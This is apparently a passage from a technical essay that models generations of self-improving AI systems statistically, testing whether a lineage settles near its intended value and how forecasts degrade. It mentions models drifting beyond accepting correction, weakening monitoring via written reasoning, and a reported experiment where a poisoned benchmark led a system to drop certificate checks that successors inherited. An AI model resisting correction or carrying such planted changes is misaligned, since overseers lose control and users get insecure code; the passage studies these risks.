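Suppose two lineages both have a = 0.95 and σ = 1 and start at the intended value, but one has its fixed point at 0 and the other at 3. They are equally stable, and evidence about stability can't distinguish them, because adding 3 points to every score in a record doesn't change the least-squares estimate of a or its standard error.

The scores do contain information about the difference, but it accumulates slowly. The last column below gives the chance that an observer correctly identifies the lineage from its full record. The observer knows a, σ, and that the fixed point is either 0 or 3, with equal probability.

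| Generations | Expected score if the fixed point is 3 | Standard deviation of either lineage's score | Chance of identifying the lineage correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 57% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 59% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 63% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 70% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 77% |

Twenty generations of perfect scoring would be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss at identifying the right lineage. With a = 0.95, the expected change per generation differs between the lineages by (1−a)·3, or 0.15 points, while the noise in each generation has a standard deviation of 1. Identifying the right lineage 95% of the time would take 481 generations, compared with 5 if a were 0.5 and about 12,000 if a were 0.99.

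### Testing for closeness

A non-significant difference between a lineage's estimated fixed point and 0 is weak evidence that the true fixed point is close to 0. With 20 transitions and a known to be 0.95, the standard error of μ is 4.47. A conventional test at the 5% level then gives a non-significant result in 95% of records when the fixed point is at 0, and in 90% when it is at 3. If the fixed point is not at 0, a developer could make this reassuring result more likely by collecting less data.

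The test should instead start by assuming that the fixed point μ is too far from the intended value, 0. Let τ be the largest acceptable distance between them. The null hypothesis is that μ is at least τ away from 0, so having too little data makes it harder for the developer to show that the lineage will settle close enough. Statisticians call this an equivalence test.

The standard version combines two one-sided tests. One must reject the hypothesis that μ is τ or higher, and the other that μ is −τ or lower. If each uses a 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for μ (the estimate ± 1.645 standard errors) to lie entirely between −τ and τ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because μ cannot be beyond both limits at once. Medicines regulators use this method for generic drugs, so a manufacturer cannot rely on a study that merely failed to find a difference. It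 usually has to show that the 90% interval for the ratio of the body's exposure to the generic to its exposure to the original lies between 80% and 125%.

For the record of 20 transitions, the 90% interval extends 7.4 points either side of the estimate. If τ is 3, such a record cannot pass, even when the estimate is exactly 0. The table shows how many transitions a settled lineage needs for an 80% chance of passing when its fixed point really is at 0, σ = 1 and a is known:

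| a | Transitions needed if τ = 3 | Transitions needed if τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 96 | 857 |
| 0.95 | 381 | 3,426 |
| 0.99 | 9,516 | 85,639 |

In practice the observer also has to estimate a, so the shortest records in the table are too optimistic. Fieller's confidence set can replace the ordinary interval, with critical values that allow for a being close to 1. The lineage passes only if the whole set lies between −τ and τ, so an unbounded set always fails. If the true fixed point μ is outside the tolerance, the lineage can pass only when the set excludes μ, which happens at most 5% of the time with a valid 95% set.

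Even with that error rate, most lineages that pass could still be off target. Suppose 90 of 100 lineages settle outside the tolerance and 5% of them pass, which is four or five lineages. If the records are so short that only 10% of the other ten pass, just one lineage will pass correctly. The developers would need longer records to make a pass convincing.

A pass also applies only to the lineage's average level. At a = 0.95 the stationary spread is 3.2 points, so even a lineage centred exactly on 0 is more than 3 points from 0 in 35% of generations. If every system has to be within the tolerance, the developers must reduce the spread as well as locate the centre.

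### Forecasts over a limited number of generations

The fixed point may not matter much. Nobody is likely to run the same building process for hundreds of generations without intervening, and developers mostly need to know how the next few systems will behave. This is a serious objection, because near-term forecasts can be good even when the fixed point is unknown.

The expected score h generations ahead is

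aʰ·x(t) + c·(1−aʰ)/(1−a).

An error in c is therefore multiplied by (1−aʰ)/(1−a). This factor is 1 for the next generation and grows towards 1/(1−a), which is the factor for the fixed point. With 20 transitions and a known, the standard error of c is about 0.22σ. Here is what that does to forecasts when a = 0.95 and σ = 1:

| Generations ahead | Standard error from c | Standard deviation from future noise | Combined |
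|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| No limit | 4.5 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

Five generations ahead, uncertainty about c accounts for only a fifth of the variance of the forecast error. The rest comes from future noise, which better estimates could not remove. Fifty generations ahead, uncertainty about c accounts for more than three-fifths of the variance.

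The pattern is similar when a is unknown. The five maps near the start of this reference have retention factors from 0.8 to 1, but all predict a fall of 0.7 from a score of 9 in the first generation. After five generations, their predicted scores range from 5.5 to 6.6. After 50 generations, they range from 5.5 down to −26.

So the objection succeeds if people check the systems every few generations and can correct what they find. Suppose developers return a lineage to the intended value after every fifth generation. With a = 0.99 and a fixed point 20 points from the intended value, a noiseless lineage never gets more than about 1 point from the intended value. If the corrections stop, the lineage moves toward the fixed point.

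The relevant interval between effective interventions is the number of generations, which can grow even if the number of months stays the same. An annual review requires a forecast four generations ahead if there are four generations a year, and about 50 generations ahead if there is one a week. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck as its models write more code. It also describes a possible future in which available computing power sets the pace of AI development and people mainly oversee and verify the work.

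Pachocki writes that OpenAI intends to build an automated AI researcher, work on alignment with it step by step and find ways to keep people in the improvement loop. This plan could keep the horizon short, and if each check were reliable, it would not require knowledge of a distant fixed point. But he warns that OpenAI's evaluations show it can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning, its main method of monitoring them, and that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in capability.

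A check is of little use if developers can no longer act on its result. If a lineage drifts past the point at which its systems accept correction, developers may not be able to reset it later. Those who plan to give up the ability to intervene therefore need evidence about the long-run level before they do so.

### When the map keeps changing

There may also be no single fixed point, because a and c are unlikely to stay the same as each generation gains new capabilities and developers revise their methods. Pu and colleagues make a similar point that when a system revises its own improvement procedure, developers must recheck any guarantees established for the old one. The available experiments are short compared with the records needed here. Of two that the survey describes, on bias in models trained on generated data, one lasted three updates and the other ten generations.

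This objection is right about real development, and it changes what an estimate means. Each building process has its own current fixed point, μ(t) = c(t)/(1−a(t)), where the lineage would settle if developers stopped revising the process. Life expectancy at birth is a similar measure, usually calculated from a single year's death rates, although no baby will live a whole life under those rates. It describes present conditions well but is a poor forecast if they change. An estimate from 20 generations of changing processes is harder to interpret. If only c varies, the estimate is roughly an average of the current fixed points, and the latest one may be far from that average.

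The latest score can also be misleading, because the fixed point itself may be moving. If it moves steadily by v per generation and a is constant, the lineage eventually trails it by v/(1−a). With a = 0.95 and v = 0.1, the lag is 2 points, so a system that scores 1 could belong to a lineage whose current fixed point is already at 3.

A lineage can stay near the intended value even if its fixed point changes. The expected next score is a weighted average of the present score and the current fixed point. If every revision keeps the current fixed point within τ of 0, and a stays between 0 and 1, a noiseless lineage that starts within τ will remain there. But developers need separate evidence for each version of the process. If they revise it in every generation, each version provides only one transition, and at a = 0.95 the standard error of its estimated fixed point is 20σ.

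Comparing two procedures directly is more practical than waiting for a long record. Pu and colleagues recommend running the original and revised procedures from matched starting states, with the same tasks and independent evaluation. In the succession map, a laboratory could use both procedures to build successors from one parent at the intended value. The difference between the average scores estimates the change in c. If a stays at 0.95, a change of 0.1 in c moves the fixed point by 2 points. Measuring this change with a standard error of 0.05 would take 800 successors from each procedure if σ = 1, so this test, like other tests of drift from the intended value, requires a lot of data.

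Fixing a process also doesn't immediately undo its earlier effects. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers poisoned the benchmark of a system that could edit its own improvement procedure. The system added an instruction to skip a check on security certificates. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code, even after further development on a clean benchmark. For that trait, the retention factor appears to have been close to 1. Even at a = 0.95, about half of a deviation would remain 13 or 14 generations after the developers repaired the process that caused it.
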